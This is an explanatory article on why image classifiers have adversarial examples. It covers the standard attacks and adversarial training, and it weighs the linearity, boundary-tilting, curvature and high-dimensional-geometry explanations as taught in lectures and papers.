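# Why adversarial examples exist: the competing explanations and how they are taught

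## What an adversarial example is and what needs explaining

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. The problem is older than deep learning. By 2004, spammers could get past simple spam filters by adding harmless words to their emails. In 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that neural networks have the same weakness, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed it independently. Researchers still disagree about why it exists. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey of the field, lists several hypotheses and calls the cause an open question.

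Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, the notes to an MIT lecture, start with a photograph of a pig that an image classifier labels correctly. When a faint layer of noise is added, the same classifier labels the picture an airliner, though a person still sees the same pig. According to *Introduction to Adversarial Examples* (2019), notes from a University of Washington course, the noise changes no pixel by more than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is little more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give an even better-known example, a panda that is labeled a "gibbon" after a change about as small.

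### Definitions

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network does this by computing a probability for every label and returning the most likely one. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label $y$, where $\theta$ is the network's adjustable parameters. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives $y$.

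The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each variable increases. Training takes the gradient with respect to the parameters $\theta$ and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker instead keeps $\theta$ fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the input image $x$, and adjusts its pixels to raise the loss.

The perturbation $\delta$ is the difference between the altered input and the original, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest perturbation allowed, measured in a stated norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. An image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If each value shifts by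 8/255, the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget on that benchmark, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the common $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

A budget only approximates "a person sees no difference", and at 8/255 the approximation is slightly off. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compared perturbations of that size with harmless edits. On one standard measure of perceptual distance, the perturbations changed the image about as much as cropping two pixels and resizing, and a minority were visible on close inspection.

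Two accuracies matter from here on:

$$\text{standard accuracy} = \Pr\big[f(x) = y\big]$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Pr\big[f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\big]$$

Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, because $\delta = 0$ is always within the budget. It is also much harder to measure. Nobody can try every $\delta$, so researchers run a strong attack and count the images that the model still gets right. The result is an upper bound, and a better attack can only lower it. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein ran AutoAttack, their set of four attacks, on more than fifty defended models and found that the published robust accuracies were often more than ten percentage points too high.

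### Two attacks and one defence

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Close to $x$, the loss changes by roughly the dot product of the gradient and $\delta$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, that product is largest when every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient component. The attack requires one gradient computation.

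Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step with a smaller step size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has exceeded the budget back to the limit. FGSM works well only if the slope at the starting point describes the whole neighbourhood, so the MIT lecture notes discourage using it for either attack or defence. PGD finds stronger examples but could still, in principle, miss the worst one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) checked this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The experiment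 makes this conjecture reasonable but does not prove it.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the data as they come. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In practice, each training step attacks a batch of images with PGD against the current network, then updates the parameters on the attacked images with their correct labels. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, justifies using the gradient at the worst-case input for the outer minimisation. Its conditions fail for real networks, because the networks are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate worst case. Mądry and colleagues still found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

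### The facts that an explanation has to cover

Almost every standard model has adversarial examples for almost every input. *Introduction to Adversarial Examples* reports that, for networks without a special defence, nearly 100% of CIFAR-10 test images can be attacked with a budget of only 2/255. Linear models fail too, so depth is not the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits perturbed by FGSM with a budget of 0.25. That budget is large, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people still read them easily. The one partial exception in their experiments was the radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near a stored reference point. Its error rate under FGSM was still 55.4%, but its average confidence in its mistakes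 was only 1.2%. Such networks generalise poorly, so they are not much of a solution.

Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that an example made for one model tends to fool another. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave the original evidence in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained a network on each. They then tested the second network on adversarial examples made for the first. Its error was 5.9%, against about 2% on clean digits, which is a fairly weak effect. But when they enlarged the same perturbations by roughly 60%, to a typical change of 0.1 per pixel, the error reached 43%. Random noise of that size produced an error of 2.7%.

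Random noise of the same size rarely fools a network, as that last figure shows. Szegedy and colleagues tried noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, and accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large brought it to zero. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Random ups and downs mostly cancel along any particular direction, so training on noisy images also gives little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise added, FGSM still fooled it 86.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without the noise.

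Finally, adversarial training helps only partly, and it usually lowers standard accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on FGSM examples. Mądry and colleagues later found that success against a one-step attack like FGSM can be misleading. At larger perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to classify those examples but had no resistance to PGD, a multi-step attack. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, its accuracy was 45.8%.

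Adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy, but not always. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that it slightly improved accuracy, reducing test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. Exceptions on harder data are scarce and small. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that robust models on four benchmarks trailed ordinary models of the same or similar architecture by 3.5 to 17.5 points on average. An explanation therefore has to account for a loss of accuracy that is common and sometimes large but doesn't always occur.

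### Pockets in the input space

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively offered the first explanation of adversarial examples in neural networks. They had found their examples by searching for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, and in this way they got a series of photographs labelled "ostrich". They were puzzled that networks that did so well on new images could also fail on images almost identical to nearly every one they classified correctly.

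They suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of extremely low probability, so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely spread that one lies close to every image. They compared the examples to the rational numbers. A rational number lies between any two real numbers, but a real number picked at random from an interval is irrational with probability one.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) turns the analogy into a classifier that judges whether a number is positive. It answers correctly for every irrational number and wrongly for every rational one. On random test numbers it is essentially perfect, but an error lies arbitrarily close to every number it gets right. So the two observations are compatible. The example doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues pointed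 to the strong non-linearity of deep networks, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with their own finding that linear classifiers fail at perturbations of about the same size.

Transfer is a bigger problem for the view that the pockets are random overfitting, meaning accidents of how one network fit one set of images. If they were, a second network trained on different images should have its pockets in different places. Since pockets fill almost none of the space, an image pushed into one network's pocket should land in the other's about as rarely as a randomly perturbed image does. In the MNIST experiment, the rates were 43% for the transferred images and 2.7% for the randomly perturbed ones. Szegedy and colleagues also concluded that their examples were not just the result of overfitting to a particular model or training set.

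Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a group of twelve separately trained networks whose outputs were averaged. Averaging should cancel the quirks of each network, but the attack still produced an error rate of 91.1%. They also moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction and found that the wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches, whereas fine pockets would have appeared as scattered points. Different networks could still share regions of error, but these results mean that something other than chance has to produce those regions.

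### Three kinds of answer

The MIT lecture notes argue that adversarial examples should not surprise anyone, since ordinary training minimises the average loss and includes no adversary. This explains why training doesn't remove the errors, but not why almost every image has errors so close to it in the first place, or why different networks share them.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists some earlier proposals: networks are too non-linear, are too linear, have seen too few examples, err only in rare cases, or rely on fragile features of images. These proposals are easier to handle when grouped by whether they locate the cause in the model, the input space, or the data. The choice among these locations matters for a student because each leads to a different prediction about whether a model must lose accuracy to become robust.

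Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the model. They argue that networks respond almost linearly to their input, so many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output. If they are right, the loss of accuracy that comes with robustness is due to present architectures and training methods, and a better model could be both accurate and robust. They hoped that stronger optimisation methods might one day make this possible by training less linear networks.

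A second group of researchers attributes adversarial examples to the input space. They argue that in very many dimensions, even a small set of errors can lie close to most points, whatever the classifier and however it was trained. Taken strictly, this predicts a limit on robustness more than a trade-off with accuracy. A model that makes any errors can be only so robust, and the way to raise that limit is to make fewer errors, so standard and robust accuracy should improve together. The theorems behind the argument concern idealised data, such as points on a high-dimensional sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

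The remaining possibility is that the cause is in the data. Images may contain patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. A model that uses them gains standard accuracy but becomes easy to attack. If the robust patterns alone cannot predict the label as well, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when a model gives up the others. A milder version of this explanation is that there is too little data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites a proof by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues that, in a simple statistical model, robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning, and that the gap grows with the dimension. The loss of accuracy would then shrink as data sets grow.

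These answers can also be true together, which complicates the prediction about trade-offs. *Feature Averaging* (2024) constructs a setting in which gradient descent provably learns fragile features even though the same data contain more robust ones. In that setting, the fragile patterns are in the data, but the training method makes the network depend on them.

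## Goodfellow's lectures, 2016-2017: networks are too linear

Ian Goodfellow was first author on the 2014 paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method, and he later taught its explanation of adversarial examples in two guest lectures. Goodfellow (2016), *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, is the slides from the first, given to a Berkeley course in October 2016, when he worked at OpenAI. Goodfellow (2017) is a lecture with the same title, given to Stanford's course on image recognition in May 2017, when he was at Google Brain. He argues that adversarial examples happen because neural networks are too linear.

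Goodfellow introduces his answer with two diagrams, each showing two classes as crosses and circles. In the overfitting diagram, the model's boundary bends around individual training points and leaves patches between them where the model is wrong. In the diagram for excessive linearity, the boundary is a straight line that classifies the training points correctly but puts other points near them on the wrong side.

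*Lecture 16*, a student's notes on the Stanford lecture, gives two reasons why Goodfellow stopped explaining adversarial examples by overfitting. First, adversarial examples transfer between models, and a second model sometimes even gives them the same wrong label. Second, if you subtract a clean image from its adversarial version and add the difference to other clean images, the results are nearly always adversarial too. He saw this as a systematic error, more like underfitting than overfitting.

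Goodfellow argues that deep networks, which can represent almost any function, behave much like linear ones because their parts are nearly linear. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A maxout unit returns the largest of several linear functions. The sigmoid is S-shaped, but designers tune networks to stay in its nearly straight middle. The LSTM, a unit for sequences, carries its memory forward mostly by addition. According to the student's notes, training is hard because the output is a complicated function of the weights. Once the weights are fixed, however, the output is a piecewise-linear function of the input, so the attacker has an easier optimisation problem than the trainer had.

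His evidence from a trained network is a plot of "nearly linear responses". In the original version, Goodfellow and colleagues moved a handwritten 4 along the FGSM direction and recorded the network's ten scores, one per digit, before the softmax function converted them to probabilities. The scores follow straight lines with a few kinks. The plot is less decisive than it looks, because adversarial examples depend on how straight the scores are within the attack budget, and the plot extends far beyond it. It runs to perturbations of 15 in either direction, while the paper's attacks on the same digits had a budget of 0.25. A network of piecewise-linear units has finitely many linear pieces, so its scores must become exactly straight far enough from the data.

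Two details in the Berkeley slides also fit the hypothesis badly. Goodfellow lists decision trees among the models that have adversarial examples, but a decision tree's output is a step function, which is flat almost everywhere. He also lists "various non-linear units" among the defences that failed, along with weight decay, dropout and averaging over several models. Those units may still have been too linear, however.

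The textbook *Deep Learning*, which Goodfellow published in 2016 with Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, is slightly more cautious than the paper. The paper's abstract calls the linear nature of networks "the primary cause" of their vulnerability. The textbook calls excessive linearity one of the primary causes, though it discusses no other. It also says that logistic regression can't resist adversarial examples because it must be linear, whereas a neural network can also represent a function that is nearly constant around each training point. Later teaching followed the lectures more than the textbook's caveat. Goodfellow kept both diagrams in his slides for a September 2017 security workshop, and later courses reused his material, including Arulraj's at Georgia Tech (2019).

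### How small changes add up

The mathematics behind the lectures is short. A linear classifier for two classes computes a score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and chooses the class by its sign. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the input changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. If no component of $\delta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, then

$$w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1$$

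The attacker reaches this limit by setting $\delta_i = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which makes every term in the sum positive. FGSM is therefore the best possible attack on a linear model under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the shift is $\varepsilon m n$, so it grows in proportion to the number of pixels even though each pixel still changes by at most $\varepsilon$.

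Take a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, and suppose that every weight has size 0.01. With a budget of 0.007, as in the panda example, the largest shift is

$$0.007 \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 10.5$$

If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.007 at random, most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n} \approx 0.027$. Choosing the signs makes the shift 388 times as large, although both perturbations are the same size. In logistic regression, a shift of 10.5 multiplies the odds between the two classes by nearly 38,000. The difference explains why random noise is harmless and why the direction of a perturbation matters so much.

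A change that is small in each pixel can be large overall. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so a change of 0.25 in each has a Euclidean length of 7. On one of the Berkeley slides, Goodfellow shows that a change of length 3.96 in the right direction is enough to turn one digit into another. So the standard attack moves an image farther than the distance between some real digits of different classes, but people still read the original digit because each pixel changes so little.

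### The 2015 experiments

The success of FGSM was the main evidence that this reasoning carries over from linear models to deep networks. FGSM uses only the slope at the starting image, so it should work well on a nearly linear model and badly on a strongly curved one. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues made softmax regression (logistic regression for more than two classes) misclassify 99.9% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network misclassified fewer, 89.4%, but its average confidence was 97.6%. With a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 (about a fifth of the standard deviation of the rescaled pixel values), a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the attacked images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

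These results show that a single step along the gradient is often enough to fool a network. They don't show that networks are linear across the whole budget, since a curved function can also rise a long way in the direction it first rises. Comparing FGSM with a stronger attack at the same budget would have shown how much the linear approximation misses, but the results include no such comparison.

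Radial basis function networks were a partial exception to FGSM's success. They contrast with linear models because their response cannot keep growing as the input moves away from a stored reference point. Their average confidence was 60.6% on clean digits and almost zero on the attacked digits that fooled them. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports a test on pure random noise, which counted an error whenever a classifier gave some digit a probability above one half. The error rate was zero for the radial basis function network, 59.8% for softmax regression and 98.35% for a maxout network. The gap between the radial basis function network and the other two supports the linearity hypothesis. The order of the other two fits it less well, because softmax regression, which is exactly linear, made fewer errors than the deep maxout network.

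They tried to build deeper networks with this kind of strongly non-linear unit. Every model that resisted the attack also had high error on its training data. They concluded that models which are easy to optimise are easy to perturb.

They argue that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that the data would produce, and so share its weak directions. To test this, they made adversarial examples with a deep maxout network and gave them to two shallow models. When the maxout network and the shallow model were both wrong, softmax regression chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the radial basis function network 54.3% of the time. With nine wrong digits to choose from, chance would give about 11%. The linear model matched the maxout network more often, as the hypothesis predicts, but the strongly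 non-linear model also matched it much more often than chance. They attributed this to a linear component in the non-linear model's behaviour, and acknowledged that their hypothesis doesn't explain all the mistakes that transfer.

### Adversarial training as a regulariser

A regulariser is anything that restrains a model from fitting the accidents of its training data, and a good one lowers the error on new data. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that adversarial training worked in this way. For logistic regression, the claim can be written out exactly. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, so that the ordinary loss is $\log(1 + e^{-y s(x)})$. The worst perturbation lowers $y\,s(x)$ by $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$, and the loss becomes

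$$\log\Big(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon \|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)}\Big)$$

Adversarial training thus penalises large weights. It resembles $\ell_1$ weight decay, a standard method that adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss. But in adversarial training the penalty is inside the logarithm and fades once the model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin, whereas the weight decay penalty never fades. In one experiment, applying weight decay to the first layer of a maxout network with a coefficient of 0.0025, one hundredth of the budget used for adversarial training, left the network stuck with more than 5% error on its training set.

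"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that adversarial training worked as a regulariser on MNIST, with a small reduction in error from 0.94% to 0.84%. The paper also describes a larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240. Without adversarial training, this network overfitted slightly and had a test error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error averaged 0.782% over five runs. Goodfellow gave his Berkeley students another example, the classification of news stories from the RCV1 collection, where adversarial training reduced the error from 7.40% to 7.12%. Adding a variant for unlabelled text, which trains the model to keep its prediction when the input is perturbed, reduced the error to 6.97%. In the abstract of a Stanford talk in January 2017, Goodfellow wrote that adversarial training "can also improve the performance of the model on naturally occurring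 data", but he didn't name a data set.

In this account, robustness and standard accuracy can rise together, but on photographs, with stronger attacks in training, they usually didn't. The network of Mądry and colleagues lost about 8 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and smaller networks have lost more. Goodfellow and colleagues had foreseen one way this could happen, which is that adversarial training makes underfitting worse in a model that already underfits. This plausibly explains the difference, since their larger MNIST network had capacity to spare and a network that must fit every perturbed photograph may not. The MNIST gains also came from training on FGSM examples, which later turned out to give little protection against multi-step attacks at larger budgets. They are therefore much better evidence that this kind of training can improve accuracy than that robustness can.

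### Tilted boundaries

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) objected that the derivation accounts only for growth in the attacker's shift $w \cdot \delta$. More pixels also increase the score $w \cdot x$ that the shift has to overcome. If both grow at the same rate, the extra pixels make no difference.

They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, about 51 times as many. On each version they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. That is a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra dimensions had not made the attack easier.

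The experiment refutes the argument in its simplest form, but its setup favours the objection. Enlarging a digit adds pixels that mostly repeat their neighbours, and the weights line up with the enlarged digit as well as they did before. If the weights instead have little to do with the image, most terms of $w \cdot x$ cancel, and the score grows only with $\sqrt{n}$ while the attacker's shift still grows with $n$. More dimensions then make the attack easier. The effect of adding dimensions therefore depends on how much of the classifier's weight goes to features that distinguish the classes.

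Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. Their images were 100 × 100 pixels. The left half was random noise, and the right half was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left half and equal weights on the right. An attacker who follows its gradient gradually turns the black half grey and then white, and by the time the classifier changes its label, a person would too. The images are very artificial, but they show that a linear classifier can have 10,000 input dimensions without having adversarial examples.

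The paper's own explanation starts from the fact that images vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest. A boundary can tilt far into a direction of low variance and still classify nearly all real images the same way, but the tilt brings it very close to them. In the paper's example, the variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the points. Yet the distance from a typical point to the boundary falls to about a sixth of its original value, because it is proportional to the cosine of the angle. It shrinks towards zero as the tilt approaches 90 degrees.

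Overfitting can produce such a tilt. When Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their half-black and half-white images with pure noise, a support vector machine that could leave a few training images unfitted stayed within 3 degrees of the ideal direction, while one that had to fit every image tilted by about 87 degrees. Although the tilted classifier was linear, its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like random noise, much like those that fool deep networks. On the MNIST 3s and 7s, the angle rose from about 4 degrees under strong regularisation to 83 degrees under weak regularisation, and the test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation.

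They suggested that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of the same overfitting, which better regularisation might cure. This is the weakest part of their case. They themselves found that ordinary weight decay helps only when it acts directly on pixel values. After a common preprocessing step that rescales every direction to equal variance, their classifier did slightly better on test digits but became far more fragile, partly because of rounding errors in the data. A boundary can therefore be tilted even when test accuracy is good. Goodfellow had also listed weight decay among the failed defences, although Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) later defended it and argued that adversarial training tends to make a model more vulnerable to other perturbations. Transfer is also a problem for their explanation, because if the tilt comes from noise in one training set, a network trained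 on different images should tilt differently.

The tilt may still be real, whatever causes it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing tilt along directions of low variance. This would explain why attacks on robust networks produce changes that look more like real images.

### Robust networks are more linear

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial training made a network more linear. If networks fail because they are too linear, it should have had the opposite effect. The researchers trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, then gave it 20 more passes through the data with adversarial examples. Before and after those passes, they measured the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which its gradient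 changes as the image changes. A linear function has zero curvature everywhere. Averaged over 100 test images, curvature fell sharply after the adversarial training. The paper describes linearity as "beneficial for robustness".

Their attack results show the same thing more directly. With a budget of 4/255, FGSM left the ordinary network with 38.0% accuracy, while a 20-step PGD attack left it with 0.2%. After adversarial training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. On an exactly linear two-class model, PGD's extra steps would gain nothing, so the gap between the attacks is a rough measure of how nonlinear a network is within the budget. Adversarial training shrank that gap from nearly 38 points to about 4. This comparison, missing from the 2014 paper, suggests that ordinary networks are a good deal less linear than FGSM's success implied.

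Curvature helps an attacker because the loss can start with a gentle slope and then steepen. Let $g$ be the size of the gradient, $c$ the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes, and $\nu$ the curvature. If the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature, the smallest successful perturbation has length

$$\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{g^2}} - 1\right)$$

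With $g = c = 1$ and almost no curvature, this length is 1. With $\nu = 4$ it is 0.5, so the attacker needs only half the change.

Lower curvature might have been a side effect of adversarial training, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks without adversarial examples and penalized curvature directly. The results on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 were as follows.

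| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28×10 | ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-28×10 | curvature penalty | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet-28×10 | adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The penalty alone produced most of the robustness, which is good evidence that reducing curvature causes at least part of the gain. It also lowered clean accuracy by more than 11 points on both networks. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also concluded from theory that networks with low curvature can be more robust.

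Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured linearity differently. They took the straight-line prediction of the loss from its gradient at $x$ and looked for the place inside the budget where the prediction is most wrong:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big|\, \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla \ell(x) \,\big|$$

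Here $\ell(x)$ is the loss at $x$. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, $\gamma$ was around 10 for networks trained against one or two steps of PGD, and around 0.1 for networks trained against four or more. Training against a weak attack can make the loss surface so nonlinear that the weak attack fails, even though a stronger attack can still find adversarial examples. This explains why some networks resisted FGSM but not PGD.

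Qin and colleagues then added $\gamma$ and a penalty on the gradient to the training loss. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 86.28% of clean images correctly and 52.81% under their strongest attack. With adversarial training instead, the same network scored 85.27% and 49.79%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, their method trained a robust network five times as fast as adversarial training.

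### A linear score has a curved loss

A learner on the fast.ai forum noticed the conflict and asked, in *Adversarial Examples and the Linearity Hypothesis*, whether anyone had tested the two claims against each other. Much of the conflict disappears because Goodfellow's plot shows the scores before the softmax function, while the later papers measure the loss, which is a curved function of those scores.

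A model whose score is exactly linear can still be very non-linear by the measure of Qin and colleagues. In the earlier example, a logistic regression model classifies an image correctly with a score of 5, and an attacker shifts the score by 10.5 in the wrong direction. The loss at the original image is about 0.007. Its gradient there is also tiny, because the model is already confident. A straight-line prediction therefore gives a loss of only 0.08 for the attacked image, while the actual loss is 5.5.

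The opposite inference also works. A loss can't be negative, so if it is close to zero at an image and nearly linear all around it, it can't rise steeply in one direction without falling below zero in the opposite one. A nearly linear loss around a well-classified image must therefore be nearly flat, which is very close to the textbook's recommendation of a function that is nearly constant around each training point. Since a constant function is also linear, both camps want the same thing around such an image.

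Qin and colleagues prove a bound that puts the two ideas side by side. Combined with the earlier derivation, it gives

$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \;\le\; \varepsilon \|\nabla \ell(x)\|_1 + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$$

The first term is Goodfellow's mechanism, in which many small changes add up along a slope. The second is the extra damage that curvature allows. A robust network needs both to be small. A linear function can have a huge first term, so "too steep" would have been a better diagnosis than "too linear".

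This doesn't settle everything in Goodfellow's favour. If a two-class network's scores were linear, FGSM would find the worst perturbation however curved the loss was, so the gap of nearly 38 points between FGSM and PGD means that an ordinary network's scores are probably curved too. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues tried to test linearity more directly by using weight decay to make networks "less linear". They found no clear effect on accuracy under attack, only on the confidence of the predictions. But weight decay shrinks the weights, and a linear function with smaller weights is still just as linear, so their experiment is better read as a crude test of steepness.

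### Random networks

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues later proved a version of the hypothesis for untrained networks in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021). Their networks have random weights, $d$ inputs and a single output whose sign is the predicted class. They scale the input to have length $\sqrt{d}$. With high probability, the output and its gradient are then both of roughly constant size, and the gradient hardly varies over a short distance, so a step of roughly constant length along the gradient changes the sign. The step is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ times the length of the input. For an image with 150,528 values, that is about a quarter of one percent, ignoring constants.

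The authors describe their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow's hypothesis. They also point out that for ReLU networks, using the same direction for every input would work as well as the gradient. This matches the reusable perturbation from the Stanford lecture. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to a broader class of units.

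Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved the same for networks with any fixed number of layers. The gradient of a ReLU network changes only when some units switch on or off. Working layer by layer, they showed that these switches change the gradient very little within a fairly large ball around the input. They describe the functions that such networks compute as "very close to linear". But if the number of layers grows fast enough with the number of inputs, a random network computes almost the same output for every input, and no adversarial examples exist.

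The theorem applies only to networks far wider than any in use. Its proof requires the narrowest layer to be wider than the logarithm of the widest layer's width, raised to the power of 240 times the number of hidden layers. Random weights are an even bigger restriction. A random network has learned nothing from data, so an adversarial example for it is only a tiny change that flips an arbitrary output. The result still matters for the rival explanations because it shows that this kind of sensitivity can arise without fragile patterns in the training data. The proof also depends on the network being nearly linear, whereas the isoperimetric proofs about high-dimensional space cover classifiers of any form.

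Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity, and the attacks on ResNet-18 suggest that it does so only in part. Only the arithmetic behind the hypothesis survives. A model with a steep slope in many input directions will fail under tiny coordinated changes, and one step along the gradient will often find them. Linearity alone doesn't cause this failure, since Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white classifier is linear, robust and perfectly accurate. Their example also shows that the mechanism doesn't force a robust model to give up accuracy. The arithmetic doesn't explain why training makes networks so steep in directions that people don't notice, or show whether a network could do without those directions and still classify photographs as well.

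## A Purdue lecture, 2020: in high dimensions every classifier can be attacked

In spring 2020, a machine-learning course at Purdue University taught an argument that seems to rule out a classifier that can't be attacked. Goodfellow's arithmetic left open that possibility because it depends on a model's weights. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 37 Robustness and Accuracy Trade Off*, says that "all classifiers are adversarial vulnerable" and that the probability of a successful attack goes to one for large images.

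Stanley Chan, who taught the course, takes these claims from two papers published in 2018. He calls the results "both general and restrictive" because they hold for every classifier but assume a particular source of data, need many dimensions, and cover only attacks that add a perturbation of limited size. Chan skips the proofs and tells students not to worry about them. Both proofs use isoperimetry, a branch of geometry that is easiest to understand from a simpler example not used in the lecture.

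### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, designed a task in which they knew the right answer for every input. Goodfellow co-wrote the paper, although it proposes a rival to his own explanation. They took random points from two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and trained networks to tell which sphere a point came from.

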